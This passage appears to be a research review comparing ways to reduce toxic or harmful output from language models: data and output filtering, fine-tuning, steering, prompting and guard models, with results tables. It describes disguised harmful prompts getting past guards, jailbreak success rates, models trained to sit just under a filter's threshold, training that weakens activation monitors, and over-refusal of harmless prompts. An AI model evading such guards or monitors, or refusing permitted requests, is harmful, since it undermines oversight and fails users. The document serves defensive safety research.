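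Xu and colleagues did not report results on this automatic test for the filtered systems, because they considered it circular to score them with a classifier. The experiments therefore do not compare how much toxicity filtering and training remove from ordinary conversation. The test probably also understates the trained chatbots' toxicity, since the scoring classifier had learned from some of the same data as the classifier that labelled their training examples. Results from another version of the chatbot, trained from scratch with the safety examples, show that the test can be misleading. The classifier flagged only 0.1% of its replies to Reddit contexts, the lowest rate of any version, and it changed the subject 97% of the time. But only 68.3% of its replies to hostile testers were acceptable.

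The researchers also tried data filtering, but only on smaller models with 400 million parameters and without human judges. On Reddit contexts, the classifier flagged 15.9% of replies from a model trained on unfiltered data. Removing offensive messages from the training data cut this to 5.8%, while removing all messages by frequently offensive authors cut it to 11.1%. Many usually polite people are occasionally rude, and the author filter keeps their posts.

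### DeepMind's comparison of data filtering and output filtering

Welbl and colleagues used a 1.4-billion-parameter model, trained on a large web corpus, that continues text rather than holding a conversation. They compared retraining it on filtered text with letting a classifier choose among up to four drafts. They tested on the 100,000 sentence openings of *RealToxicityPrompts*, first with continuations of up to 20 tokens and then up to 100. The table gives the probability of toxicity, which is the share of openings that produced at least one toxic continuation in 25.

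| System | Toxic openings, short | Harmless openings, short | Toxic openings, long | Harmless openings, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 0.87 | 0.44 | 0.86 | 0.37 |
| Strictest training-data filter | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Output filter | 0.31 | 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.02 |
| Both | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.00 |

On short continuations, the output filter beat the strictest data filter, but on longer continuations of toxic openings the order reversed. The long test also dropped unfinished sentences at the end of each sample. Welbl and colleagues had noticed that cutting text off after 20 tokens can split a harmless word and leave an offensive one, which sets off the classifier. This may explain some of the data-filtered model's measured toxicity in the short test. Either way, the ranking on toxic openings depends on a detail of the test that is unrelated to how people would use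 the model.

Combining the two treatments gave the best result in every column. If we make the simplifying assumption that all 25 tries carry the same independent risk, the output filter removed about 81% of toxic short continuations of toxic openings from the standard model and about 84% from the model trained on the cleanest data. These figures show no sign that training had removed the easy cases and left the filter with the hard ones. The two treatments used different classifiers, which may be why their effects added up so well.

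To limit circular scoring, the researchers built the filter on their own classifier, which labelled 96.8% of held-out comments correctly, and scored the outputs with Perspective. The two classifiers have related training labels, but Perspective still detected toxic text that the filter had missed.

Welbl and colleagues also asked people to rate 300 continuations from each system, oversampling those with high Perspective scores and correcting the averages for this. The human ratings also showed that all the methods reduced toxicity, and they ranked the systems in largely the same order as Perspective, but they matched its scores much less well on individual texts. Among continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75, people found far fewer toxic than the scores implied, and the gap widened as the detoxification got stronger. After the strongest treatments, most of the high-scoring continuations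 were false positives, many of which mentioned a minority identity.

As real toxicity becomes rarer, false alarms make up a growing share of what a classifier flags. The difference between 0.87 and 0.31 is therefore good evidence that filtering works, but the difference between 0.31 and 0.08 may overstate the improvement readers would notice. Perspective was also unreliable for evaluating the output filter in particular. Its scores on the filtered model's continuations had a rank correlation of 0.35 with human ratings, compared with 0.62 for the filter's own classifier.

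On a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the standard model was 50.1% accurate, compared with 34.9% for the model trained on the cleanest data and 41.9% for an untreated model less than a third the size. The output filter doesn't change the model's knowledge, but it can require up to four times as much computation per reply. Human raters saw little difference in grammar or coherence among the systems.

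### NVIDIA's test of further training

In *Exploring the Limits of Domain-Adaptive Training for Detoxifying Large-Scale Language Models*, Wang, Ping and colleagues (2022) studied domain-adaptive training, which is cheaper than retraining a large model from scratch. Developers take a finished model and continue training it on non-toxic text, usually from a cleaned web corpus. Wang and colleagues instead had the model write its own training text, discarded the half that Perspective scored as more toxic, and trained the model on the rest.

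On a model with 1.3 billion parameters, training on self-written text cut the probability of toxicity across all the *RealToxicityPrompts* openings from 59% to 37%. Training on cleaned web text, the more conventional method, reached only 43%. An output filter with up to four drafts reached 39%, and combining the filter with training on self-written text reached 21%. Wang and colleagues conclude that the filter is less effective than their training method, but the difference is two percentage points, and the filter beats training on cleaned web text by four. The filter also left the model's ability to predict ordinary text unchanged, while the training made it slightly worse. Unlike the filter, the training did not slow the model down.

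The experiment used Perspective to select the training text, choose among the filter's drafts and score the results, so the evaluation is circular for both methods. The filter's measured results are still imperfect because it has to return one of its four drafts even when all four fail the Perspective check.

Even so, the filter did oddly poorly on toxic openings, reducing the probability of toxicity only from 90% to 78%. If the four drafts are independent and the filter stops at the first one that Perspective accepts, about 41% of the model's raw drafts would have to be toxic for an opening to have a 50% chance of at least one toxic result in 25 filtered tries. Wang and colleagues suggest that models rarely write harmless continuations of toxic openings. Yet the DeepMind filter reached 31% from nearly the same starting rate, also with four drafts, even though its classifier differed from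 the scorer, which should have been a handicap. Differences between the models or in how the teams built their filters must account for this 47-point gap, which is far larger than the two-point gap between filtering and training.

The NVIDIA team also applied the training to models of up to 530 billion parameters. Before this training, models of all sizes were about equally toxic, but toxicity was harder to reduce in the larger ones. The same training cut toxicity from 57% to 30% in the smallest model and from 59% to 43% in the largest. Extra training brought the largest down to 39%, but its accuracy on a set of standard tasks fell by nearly six points. Human raters confirmed the general pattern, and their average scores for 19 systems correlated closely with Perspective's. The output filter wasn't one of the 19, so the human ratings neither support nor contradict the comparison between it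 and training.

### Why the early results may not carry over

None of these models had the preference training that chatbots now get. The DeepMind and NVIDIA models continued whatever text they received, so they were likely to produce offensive text when given an offensive opening. BlenderBot had learned to converse, but its only safety training was the experimental method, which taught it to change the subject. A modern model can also decline, disagree or answer part of a request. The early experiments are evidence about data filtering and imitation of safe examples, which are only part of what developers now do.

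Baseline rates of harmful output have also changed. *GR-SAP* (2026), a paper on keeping models safe during fine-tuning, reports the share of harmful replies from four open models on four sets of safety prompts. The averages are 0.6% for OLMo 2, 3.7% for Llama 3, 12.4% for Qwen2.5 and 37.3% for Mistral. These figures cover harmful content in general, so they aren't comparable with toxicity scores from 2021. But they show that one can infer little about language models in general from a result on one of them. On these prompts, a filter could catch far more harmful replies from Mistral than from OLMo 2, which produces almost none. The rate also depends on the prompts, with Qwen2.5's ranging from 0.7% on one set to 41.5% on another.

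A model's rate of harmful replies can also change after its developer has finished training it. In *HyperSafe* (2026), fine-tuning raised the average share of harmful replies from 1–5% to 19–31%, depending on the benchmark. A company that adapts an aligned model for its own business may accidentally undo some of the alignment, while a separate filter would keep working as before.

Both safety training and filters have changed since then, and today's guard models are often many times larger than BlenderBot's classifiers. The old ranking could therefore have shifted in either direction.

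### Comparisons on newer models

Few studies from 2025 and 2026 test both a guard model and preference training on the same model. The closest is in Arabic and measures refusals instead of toxicity. In *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026) tested five instruction-tuned models on 1,254 harmful and 10,823 harmless prompts. They tried Llama Guard 3 as a guardrail, supervised fine-tuning on a mix of helpful answers and refusals, and the same fine-tuning with either the guard or DPO added. Each cell below gives the percentages of harmful and harmless prompts refused, in that order.

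| Model | Original | Guard only | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned, then guard | Fine-tuned, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 7B | 86.2 / 19.4 | 86.7 / 19.4 | 92.3 / 16.5 | 89.2 / 16.9 | 88.1 / 16.3 |
| Fanar 9B | 74.7 / 28.8 | 82.2 / 5.4 | 90.0 / 14.0 | 93.7 / 22.0 | n/a |
| Llama 3 8B | 79.6 / 10.6 | 81.7 / 14.0 | 92.8 / 22.0 | 89.9 / 18.5 | 96.2 / 31.3 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 71.1 / 9.5 | 72.8 / 10.1 | 92.8 / 22.6 | 82.4 / 14.8 | 86.1 / 17.9 |
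| Qwen2.5 7B | 69.9 / 8.3 | 71.5 / 8.8 | 92.4 / 18.6 | 86.9 / 11.6 | 89.5 / 13.7 |

Fine-tuning did better than the guard on harmful prompts, the reverse of the Facebook ranking. It raised refusals by 6 to 23 percentage points, while the guard alone raised them by less than 8. But fine-tuning also roughly doubled refusals of harmless prompts for Llama and both Qwen models. In an early trial, Zbib and colleagues trained the models on refusals alone, and within ten training steps three of the five were refusing more than 80% of harmless prompts.

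The guard and DPO can be compared more directly, since both start from the same fine-tuned model. On all four models with results for both, whichever method refused more harmful prompts also refused more harmless ones. An operator could prefer either, depending on whether answering harmful prompts or refusing harmless ones is the worse mistake.

The guard's poor results are weak evidence about guards in general. Llama Guard 3 doesn't officially support Arabic, and Zbib and colleagues picked each model's fine-tuning recipe by its results on the test prompts, which favours training. Some of the guard's results are also hard to explain. A guard that only blocks can add refusals but never remove them, yet on four of the five fine-tuned models, refusals of harmful prompts fell when the guard was added. On the original Fanar model, refusals of harmless prompts fell from 28.8% to 5.4%. The automatic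 judge may have missed some of the guard's own refusals, or the runs may have differed in some other way.

The outcome measure also captures toxicity only indirectly. People examined 44 replies that did not effectively refuse harmful prompts and classed 25 of them as harmful. The other 19 were partial refusals, confused answers or safe changes of direction.

The harmful examples used for fine-tuning were in Modern Standard Arabic, and the benefit only partly carried over to Arabizi, the informal Arabic that people type in Latin letters. The fine-tuned Qwen 3B model refused only 35% of harmful Arabizi prompts, up from 23%. As with BlenderBot's trouble with hostile testers, the training worked best on inputs like those it had used. A guard could well have the same problem, but the Arabizi test of the fine-tuned models didn't include one.

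A guard can do far better in a language it supports. Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, put Jev, a decision model, in front of a small Qwen2.5 model. The share of harmful English prompts that got an answer fell from 73.2% to 2.4%, while refusals of harmless prompts, many of them written to sound dangerous, rose from 1.2% to 10.8%. Most of the benefit came from checking prompts. In a second configuration, Jev also reviewed the model's replies to borderline prompts. This review cut answers to harmful prompts only from 6.5% to 5.6% and raised refusals of harmless ones from 1.6% to 4.0%. The study did not include a safety-trained version of the Qwen model, so it doesn't show whether training would have worked as well.

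Other recent work has the opposite gap, testing safety training without comparing it to a filter. In the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), the Qwen team used its guard model as a reward for training a chatbot with four billion parameters, a newer method related to Facebook's baked-in one. The chatbot's safety score, as measured by a different guard model, rose from about 60 to over 97. When the reward came from the guard alone, the chatbot became safe mainly by refusing a great deal, so the team added a penalty for excessive refusals. The team used the original chatbot as the baseline, but didn't test that chatbot with the same guard as a filter, which would have repeated the Facebook comparison with current technology.

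*A Biosecurity Agent for Lifecycle LLM Biosecurity Alignment* (2025) tests both DPO and guards. DPO cut the success rate of attacks from 59.7% to 3.0%, and the strictest guard setting let the fewest jailbreaks through but flagged more harmless prompts. The paper covers biological misuse, where the danger lies in specific information, so its results provide little evidence about insults or hate. *UniDetox* (2025) measures toxicity on models including GPT-2 XL and LLaMA 2, but compares a training method mainly with steering.

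Later experiments have neither confirmed nor overturned the early advantage for filters. The best evidence for it is still one classifier on one chatbot from 2020, and the main recent result against it comes from a guard tested outside its supported languages. Later work has given more support to combining the two methods, which worked well in both the DeepMind and NVIDIA experiments.

Ball and Haupt (2025), in *Don't Walk the Line*, argue that developers should train a model with its filter in mind. If training rewards a model simply for getting past the filter, they say, it learns to write replies that fall just on the permitted side of the threshold, where the filter makes most of its mistakes. They instead reward replies for being far from the threshold in either direction. A clearly harmless reply gets through and a clearly harmful one gets blocked, so both are easier to handle than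 a borderline one. Their reward is

R = u + |t − 0.5|

where u is a helpfulness score, t is the filter's estimate of the probability that the reply is unsafe, and 0.5 is the filter's threshold.

They tested this on four models with between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters, all behind Llama Guard 2, and had GPT-4.1 judge what reached the user. The extra training lowered the average harmfulness score for every model, from 0.19 to 0.04 for a Qwen model with seven billion parameters, for example. For the largest model, the reduction was not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Helpfulness rose slightly or showed no significant change, which suggests that the systems weren't just refusing more. Both versions of each model had the filter, so the experiment measures what training adds to a filtered model. It doesn't show how the trained models would have behaved without a filter.

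## Experiments comparing steering during generation with fine-tuning

Steering changes the probability of each token before the model produces it, whereas an output filter checks text the model has already written. Whether steering works better than fine-tuning depends on the steering method. In 2020, further training on non-toxic text outperformed the simplest steering methods, but a better steering method outperformed it a year later.

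### How steering works

PPLM adjusts the model's activations up to ten times before each token to lower a classifier's toxicity rating. *GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020) reports that PPLM took 3.1 seconds per token on the largest GPT-2 model, compared with 0.06 seconds for the model alone.

GeDi reweights the main model's next-token probabilities using a smaller language model trained to generate either toxic or non-toxic text, depending on a label. The small model processes the text so far under each label and gives every possible next token two probabilities. Bayes' rule turns these into the probability that the text, with that token added, is non-toxic. GeDi raises this probability to a power ω and multiplies the main model's probability for the token by the result. If ω were 2, a token that left the text 90% likely to be non-toxic would get a weight of 0.81, and one that left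 it 30% likely would get 0.09. The small model covers all of the more than 20,000 candidate tokens in two passes, whereas an ordinary classifier would have to run separately on each one. GeDi took 0.095 seconds per token.

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, use two extra models: an "expert" fine-tuned on non-toxic comments and an "anti-expert" fine-tuned on toxic ones. The new probability of each token is

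P(token) × (P⁺(token) / P⁻(token))^α

rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. P comes from the main model, P⁺ from the expert and P⁻ from the anti-expert, and α sets the strength. Suppose the expert gives a word a probability of 2% and the anti-expert gives it 8%. With α at 2, the setting that Liu and colleagues chose, the word's weight falls to a sixteenth. Words that both models find equally likely keep their weight.

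The DExperts formula resembles the one for ideal preference training, which also multiplies the original probability by a factor that depends on a score. But DExperts rescales after every token, while the ideal formula rescales once for the whole reply. DExperts can therefore cause the same distortion as a banned-word list, where the model starts a sentence and is then steered away from its natural ending.

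**Self-debiasing.** In *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*, Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021) get the contrast from the main model itself by computing its next-word probabilities twice, once normally and once after a prefix that describes the text as containing, for example, rude or disrespectful language. They scale down the probability of any word that the prefix makes more likely and leave the others alone. This takes no training data, but the model must be able to recognise toxicity. Schick and colleagues tested whether models could identify six undesirable attributes in texts. The largest T5 model's answers matched Perspective's 87% of the time, while the smallest GPT-2 did no better than chance.

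*FineSteer* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual way to steer a model by adding a vector to its activations. Researchers pair each prompt in a set with a preferred and an undesired reply, run both through the model and record the activations at one layer. They subtract the undesired activations from the preferred ones and average the differences to get a steering vector v. While the model generates text, they add λv to its activations at that layer, where λ sets the strength of the steering.

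#### What an outside vendor can use

| Method | Access it needs |
|---|---|
| Prompting | Permission to add instructions to the prompt |
| GeDi and DExperts | Probabilities for the next token, and a second model that uses the same tokens |
| Self-debiasing | Probabilities for the next token under two different prompts |
| PPLM | The model's weights and activations |
| Adding a direction | The ability to read and change activations |

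A vendor without the weights can therefore use the methods in the first three rows, as long as the model's provider reveals token probabilities. Liu and colleagues steered Ada, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3, in this way. OpenAI's service gave them probabilities for only the 100 most likely tokens at each step, but that was enough to cut the probability of toxicity from 0.515 to 0.111. However, the vendor's system has to choose each token itself and send the longer text back to get the next probabilities. A provider can also stop supplying the probabilities, which would leave the vendor with prompting and filters.

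### Further training against early steering

Gehman and colleagues trained GPT-2 further on about 150,000 web documents, the least toxic 2% of a large collection. They compared this with three methods that don't change the model's weights and with a "non-toxic label" method. The label method trains the model on labelled documents, then puts the non-toxic label in front of each prompt. The table gives the probability of toxicity.

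| Method | Toxic openings | Harmless openings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.88 | 0.48 |
| Further training on non-toxic text | 0.59 | 0.23 |
| Non-toxic label | 0.84 | 0.44 |
| Banned words | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| Vocabulary shifting | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| PPLM (ten tries, not 25) | 0.49 | 0.17 |

Further training reduced toxicity clearly more than banning words or shifting vocabulary. It also harmed the model's predictions of ordinary web text slightly less than vocabulary shifting did. Perplexity (higher means worse predictions) rose from 18.0 to 18.6 with further training and to 19.0 with vocabulary shifting. None of the methods was reliable, though. For 327 openings, every model and method produced at least one continuation that Perspective scored 0.9 or higher for toxicity.

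PPLM has the best scores in the table, but they come from only ten tries per opening. If all openings of a given kind carried the same risk, 25 tries would raise its figures to about 0.81 and 0.37, close to those for vocabulary shifting. Because openings differ in risk, the actual figures for 25 tries would be lower. PPLM also ran on a larger GPT-2 and drew each token from only the ten most likely, which may have helped it.

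Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison on a larger GPT-2 with 25 tries for every method, using only harmless openings. As a rough guide to fluency, they used perplexity, which measures how well an even larger GPT-2 predicts the generated text.

| Method | Probability of toxicity | Perplexity of output |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.520 | 25.5 |
| PPLM | 0.518 | 32.6 |
| Non-toxic expert on its own | 0.464 | 40.6 |
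| Further training on non-toxic text | 0.360 | 31.2 |
| GeDi | 0.217 | 60.0 |
| DExperts with anti-expert only | 0.191 | 52.0 |
| DExperts with both | 0.128 | 32.4 |

PPLM's advantage disappeared, and DExperts reduced toxicity much more than further training did, with about the same loss of fluency. Krause and colleagues had reported that GeDi made GPT-2 less toxic without reducing linguistic quality, but in this test GeDi's output had the highest perplexity of any method.

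The DExperts result is better evidence for learning from toxic examples than for steering. Further training used only non-toxic text, and the non-toxic expert, which also learned only from acceptable comments, did little on its own. The anti-expert, which learned from toxic comments, brought the figure down to 0.191 by itself. Liu and colleagues didn't test preference training, which also learns from a contrast between good and bad text. Their human ratings showed a smaller improvement. On 120 openings, raters judged DExperts less toxic than GPT-2 only 10% more often than the reverse, and equally fluent.

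The amount of data needed may matter more than the ranking to an operator with its own definition of offensive language. DExperts reduced toxicity about as much as GeDi when its expert and anti-expert were trained on only about 650 comments each, with roughly three minutes of fine-tuning on one graphics card.

### Toxic training data can make steering work better

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that a model can be easier to steer when it has seen more toxic text, whereas data filtering assumes that less toxic text makes a model easier to keep polite. They trained versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with one billion parameters, on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts. They steered 30 of each model's attention heads (components that pass information between tokens) at three strengths.

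They suggest that a model trained on few toxic examples represents toxicity in a direction that overlaps with unrelated concepts, so steering away from toxicity disturbs those concepts too. Consistent with this, simple classifiers detected toxicity more accurately from the activations of the model trained with 4chan data. Each cell below lists, in order, average toxicity on ToxiGen (a collection of texts about minority groups), toxicity on *RealToxicityPrompts*, and the model's loss, which is its error in predicting ordinary web text. Both toxicity scores range from 0 to 100.

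| Treatment | Clean training data | With 10% 4chan data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 / 31.2 / 2.60 | 49.5 / 46.1 / 2.62 |
| Prompting | 32.1 / 31.0 / 2.62 | 29.1 / 24.8 / 2.62 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 / 28.0 / 2.68 | 37.6 / 25.8 / 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 / 29.7 / 2.71 | 27.5 / 13.0 / 2.73 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 / 24.8 / 2.63 | 16.3 / 20.1 / 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 / 20.4 / 2.72 | 8.2 / 14.3 / 2.85 |
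| Strong steering | 19.8 / 13.3 / 2.88 | 2.6 / 7.1 / 3.23 |

On the clean model, medium steering did much better than DPO with about the same loss. But the steering targeted toxicity, while the fine-tuning and DPO used general instruction and preference data aimed mainly at helpfulness.

Li and colleagues emphasise that weak steering on the 4chan-trained model beats fine-tuning and DPO on the clean one. The results are mixed when steering and DPO both start from the 4chan-trained model. DPO produced less toxicity than medium steering on RealToxicityPrompts and had a lower loss, but even weak steering did far better than DPO on ToxiGen. The team trained its toxicity classifiers on ToxiGen texts, which may partly explain why steering did best there.

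Strong steering made the 4chan-trained model much worse at predicting text, adding 0.61 to its loss, which raises perplexity by about 84%. It also cut the success rate of an automated jailbreak from 82% to 38.5% on that model, compared with a fall from 80% to 46% on the clean model. With 200 attack prompts, the difference between 38.5% and 46% could be due to chance.

Training on 4chan data also creates a risk for open-weight models, because anyone running one can switch steering off. Without steering, the model trained with 4chan data was considerably more toxic than the one trained without it. In these small models, steering worked best when 4chan data made up 10% of the training data, and less well when it made up more. Li and colleagues say developers should determine the right amount by experiment.

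### Using an internal signal for training

The internal signal that makes steering possible can also guide fine-tuning. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, to detect toxicity in Gemma 3 1B. The model generated five replies to each of 10,000 toxic comments. They used the probe to select the least and most toxic reply to each comment, then used DPO to train the model to prefer the least toxic one. In a second version, they selected the replies with an ordinary text classifier instead.

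The share of toxic replies fell from 23% to 11% after training with the text classifier, and to 14% or 15% after training with probes. With only 100 test prompts and one training run, the fall to 11% is statistically significant, but the difference between the classifier and the probes isn't. The same text classifier also scored the final replies, which favours the version trained with it. Perplexity on Wikipedia text was about 37 in all three trained versions.

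The choice of signal mattered more for later monitoring. After DPO with the text classifier, newly trained probes detected toxicity in the model's activations with an AUC of 0.77, compared with 0.93 or 0.99 after DPO with probes. AUC is a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Training on a text classifier's choices may weaken guardrails that monitor activations, even though it makes the replies less toxic.

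Wehner and Fritz's experiment shows that DPO aimed specifically at toxicity can halve it in a small model, a much larger effect than Li and colleagues got from general preference data on their clean model. Wehner and Fritz didn't steer the model, so their experiment doesn't show whether steering works better than DPO.

### What steering costs in 2026

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) report in *From Black Box to Controller* that GPT-2 had a toxicity probability of 0.008 when steered with their method, NeuroSteer, compared with 0.210 after LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small number of added weights, and 0.360 after further training. NeuroSteer uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses activations as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The method amplifies the features that are more common in the wanted kind of text.

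Those figures are not a fair comparison. Chen and colleagues warn that the models differ in size. Several of the comparison results, including the one for unsteered GPT-2, also match those of Liu and colleagues to the last digit. Liu and colleagues got theirs in 2021 from a model over six times the size of the one Chen and colleagues steered. Perspective, which scored the toxicity, has changed since then, and that may account for part of the improvement.

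Their tests of other traits include fine-tuned versions of GPT-2, and the results are less one-sided. At the higher of two strengths, steering turned agreement into disagreement in 66% of cases, compared with 44% for full fine-tuning. In the opposite direction, fine-tuning succeeded in 76% of cases and steering in 69%. Increasing the steering strength beyond a certain point brought little benefit. In tests of continuing negative openings positively, moderate steering succeeded 98.4% of the time with a perplexity of 34. The strongest setting succeeded 99.2% of the time, but perplexity rose to 126.

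In *Right Token, Right Time*, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) measured how steering against toxicity affects replies to ordinary requests. They gave 200 everyday instructions to Gemma 2 2B, and two AI judges compared each modified reply with the model's normal one. A win rate of 50% means the judges had no overall preference.

| Method | Win rate (GPT-5 mini / Claude Sonnet 4.6) | Perplexity | Repetition |
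|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | n/a | 23.0 | 0.01 |
| Safety prompt | 42.4% / 46.3% | 23.5 | 0.01 |
| Steering every token | 43.2% / 44.9% | 41.2 | 0.09 |
| Steering a random half | 50.1% / 52.3% | 30.2 | 0.04 |
| Steering the half that most need it | 57.1% / 56.4% | 24.5 | 0.02 |

Steering every token raised perplexity by 79% and made the text much more repetitive. On Llama 3.1 8B, perplexity rose by 72%. For each task, the researchers had chosen the strongest steering that kept the text fluent on a separate set of examples, so a setting that looks safe on toxic prompts can still damage replies to everyday ones.

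Most of this damage is avoidable, because many tokens are already harmless and steering them changes the wording for no benefit. The method in the last row measures how far each token's activations are from the wanted direction and steers only the tokens furthest from it. A more elaborate version also takes recent tokens into account and steers more when a reply keeps moving away from that direction. In a separate test with short replies, it lowered the average toxicity score by 0.24, compared with 0.12 for steering half the tokens at random. Eshraghi and colleagues didn't compare any of these methods with fine-tuning.

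Steering can also cause over-refusal. Weng and colleagues note that methods that push every prompt towards refusal also reject a large fraction of harmless requests. Their own system first checks whether a prompt resembles those that need intervention, so it is partly a filter.

### Prompting as a cheap baseline

Anyone who can edit a model's instructions can ask it to be polite, without a second model or access to probabilities. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, a short request for respectful and unbiased text cut the clean model's toxicity by about a fifth on ToxiGen but had almost no effect on RealToxicityPrompts. The request cut the 4chan-trained model's toxicity by more than 40% on both tests, with no measurable loss, and did better on both than supervised fine-tuning of the same model.

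Eshraghi and colleagues used a much sterner prompt with a list of strict rules, which they had refined through repeated testing. The judges liked its replies about as little as those from full-strength steering, even though perplexity and repetition were almost unchanged. Selective steering reduced toxicity more than the prompt did, unless steering was limited to a very small share of tokens.

Both studies probably understate what prompting can do in a current chatbot, because they used base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions. Wehner and Fritz chose a base model too, because the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 3 1B hardly ever gave toxic replies. The large reductions from steering therefore come from models that are much more toxic to begin with than a typical chatbot.

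## Experiments measuring what a guardrail adds to an aligned model

A typical chatbot has already had alignment training, so it refuses many harmful requests without any guardrail. If a company adds a guardrail and the combined system refuses 95 of 100 harmful prompts, the guardrail may have stopped nearly all of them or none. The guardrail share separates the two sources of refusals:

guardrail share = guardrail blocks / (guardrail blocks + model refusals)

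A guardrail can have a high share and still prevent little harm. Suppose a model refuses 90 of 100 harmful prompts by itself and answers the other ten. An input guard blocks 90 of the 100 prompts, 85 that the model would have refused and five that it would have answered. The model refuses five of the remaining ten and answers five. The guardrail share is 90/95, or about 95%, but the marginal effect is only five fewer harmful answers.

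The share also depends on which component acts first. If the guard checked the model's replies instead and caught the same five harmful answers, its share would be 5/95, or about 5%, but users would benefit just as much. Researchers have to run the same prompts with the guardrail switched off to find its marginal effect.

### One guard with shares from 0% to 99%

Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) measured both quantities in *0%, 45%, or 99%*. They put WildGuard, an open guard model, in front of two open models, InternVL3-8B and Pixtral-12B. They took harmful requests from HarmBench, a public collection, and disguised them in two ways (types A and B below). They ran 100 prompts for each combination of model and disguise.

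When WildGuard flagged a prompt, the system sent a canned refusal and never called the model. The researchers counted a block only if the output matched that canned text exactly, because a looser match could have included the model's own refusals. An AI judge, GPT-5 mini, identified those. The table gives the results when WildGuard received the disguised prompt, as a guard in real use would.

| Model and prompt type | Guard blocks | Model refusals | Guardrail share | Harmful replies without guard | Harmful replies with guard |
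|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3, type A | 28 | 34 | 45% | 57 | 48 |
| InternVL3, type B | 30 | 44 | 41% | 39 | 25 |
| Pixtral, type A | 28 | 35 | 44% | 60 | 44 |
| Pixtral, type B | 30 | 43 | 41% | 51 | 31 |

More of the refusals came from the models than from WildGuard. WildGuard still reduced harmful replies by 9 to 20 per 100 prompts, and three of the four reductions were statistically significant. Across the four rows, it blocked prompts 116 times and prevented 59 harmful replies, so about half of the blocked prompts seem to have been ones that would not have produced a harmful reply.

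That estimate is rough because a model can answer the same prompt differently on another run. The judging was also imperfect. In the first row, the blocks, refusals and harmful replies add up to 110 for 100 prompts, so at least ten replies must have been counted as both a refusal and harmful.

The researchers then let WildGuard read the original request while the model received the disguised one, which no deployed guard could do. WildGuard blocked 98 of 100 prompts in every row, its share rose to 99%, and harmful replies fell to one per 100. The apparent marginal effect was 38 to 59 points, around three to six times the realistic figure. When the harmful content reached the model by a route the guard couldn't inspect, the guard's share was 0%.

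An evaluator could easily produce the 99% result by accident. Zhang and colleagues examined other researchers' test code and found that one widely used benchmark stores the plain request and the disguised version side by side, without marking which is which. They found no published result inflated by this mistake, but their own tests show how large the error can be. They tested a defence called ECSO, which has the model re-examine its answer and sometimes rewrite it. Its largest measured benefit fell from 63 points to a statistically insignificant 3 when ECSO was given only the disguised prompt.

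Guardrail share also works only for guardrails that send their own refusals. SemanticSmooth, another defence in the study, paraphrases a prompt several times and chooses among the model's replies by majority vote. Because it always sends one of the model's own replies, counting canned refusals would give it a share of zero. Yet it cut InternVL3's harmful replies to type A prompts from 57% to 2%, though for type B prompts only from 39% to 30%. Marginal effect is the better measure for comparing different kinds of guardrail.

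### Jev on undisguised prompts

The Jev experiment allows a more exact calculation because the model's replies were identical with and without Jev. Cognetti and Krishnamachari generated one reply from Qwen2.5-1.5B for each prompt, stored it, and worked out what each guardrail configuration would have done with it. They work at the University of Southern California, not at TypeSafe AI, the company that makes Jev.

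Without a guardrail, the model answered 527 of 720 harmful prompts. When Jev checked the prompts, it blocked 698, the model refused five and the model answered 17. Jev therefore made 99% of the refusals (the guardrail share), but it prevented only 510 answers. The model would have refused the other 188 prompts that Jev blocked, or 27% of its blocks, anyway. Jev also blocked 24 of the 27 harmless prompts that the system refused, so in this case the guardrail caused most of the over-refusal.

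The results varied between the two sources of harmful prompts. AdvBench supplied 520, and XSTest supplied 200 along with the 250 harmless prompts.

| Harmful prompts from | Answered without Jev | Blocked by Jev | Answered with Jev | Blocks the model would have refused anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 67.1% | 99.4% | 0.4% | 33% |
| XSTest | 89.0% | 90.5% | 7.5% | 10% |

Jev had higher recall on AdvBench than on XSTest, but its marginal effect was larger on XSTest, at 81.5 points against 66.7 on AdvBench. Both Jev and the model recognised AdvBench prompts more easily, so their refusals overlapped more on that dataset.

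Results on AdvBench also revealed little about the effect of changing the blocking threshold. Jev's average harmfulness score was 0.98 for AdvBench prompts and 0.87 for the harmful XSTest prompts. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.765 cut refusals of harmless prompts from 10.8% to 4.0%, but it nearly doubled the share of harmful XSTest prompts that got an answer, from 7.5% to 14.5%. The share for AdvBench stayed below 1%.

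#### Whether a second check helps

Cognetti and Krishnamachari compared the simpler system with the one that also reviews replies to borderline prompts, at equal refusal rates for harmless prompts. They matched the rates because either system can catch more harm by refusing more prompts. When both refused 4% of harmless prompts, reviewing replies cut the share of harmful prompts answered from 4.6% to 3.9%, or about five fewer out of 720. At 10%, it cut the share from 2.4% to 2.1%, or about two fewer.

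Even these small gains may not be real, because the researchers chose the thresholds on the same prompts they used to measure the gains. When they instead chose the thresholds on 60% of the prompts and tested on the rest, the best setting for the more elaborate system used no reply review. Both systems answered 2.8% of the harmful prompts and refused 14.0% of the harmless ones. That refusal rate was above the 10% limit the researchers had set when choosing thresholds.

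Jev received each reply without the question that prompted it, which may explain why the review was so inaccurate. It blocked 13 replies at its original settings, and one of the researchers judged six of them to be safe. It also blocked the reply to a question about staging a massacre for a TV show, although it had let the question itself through.

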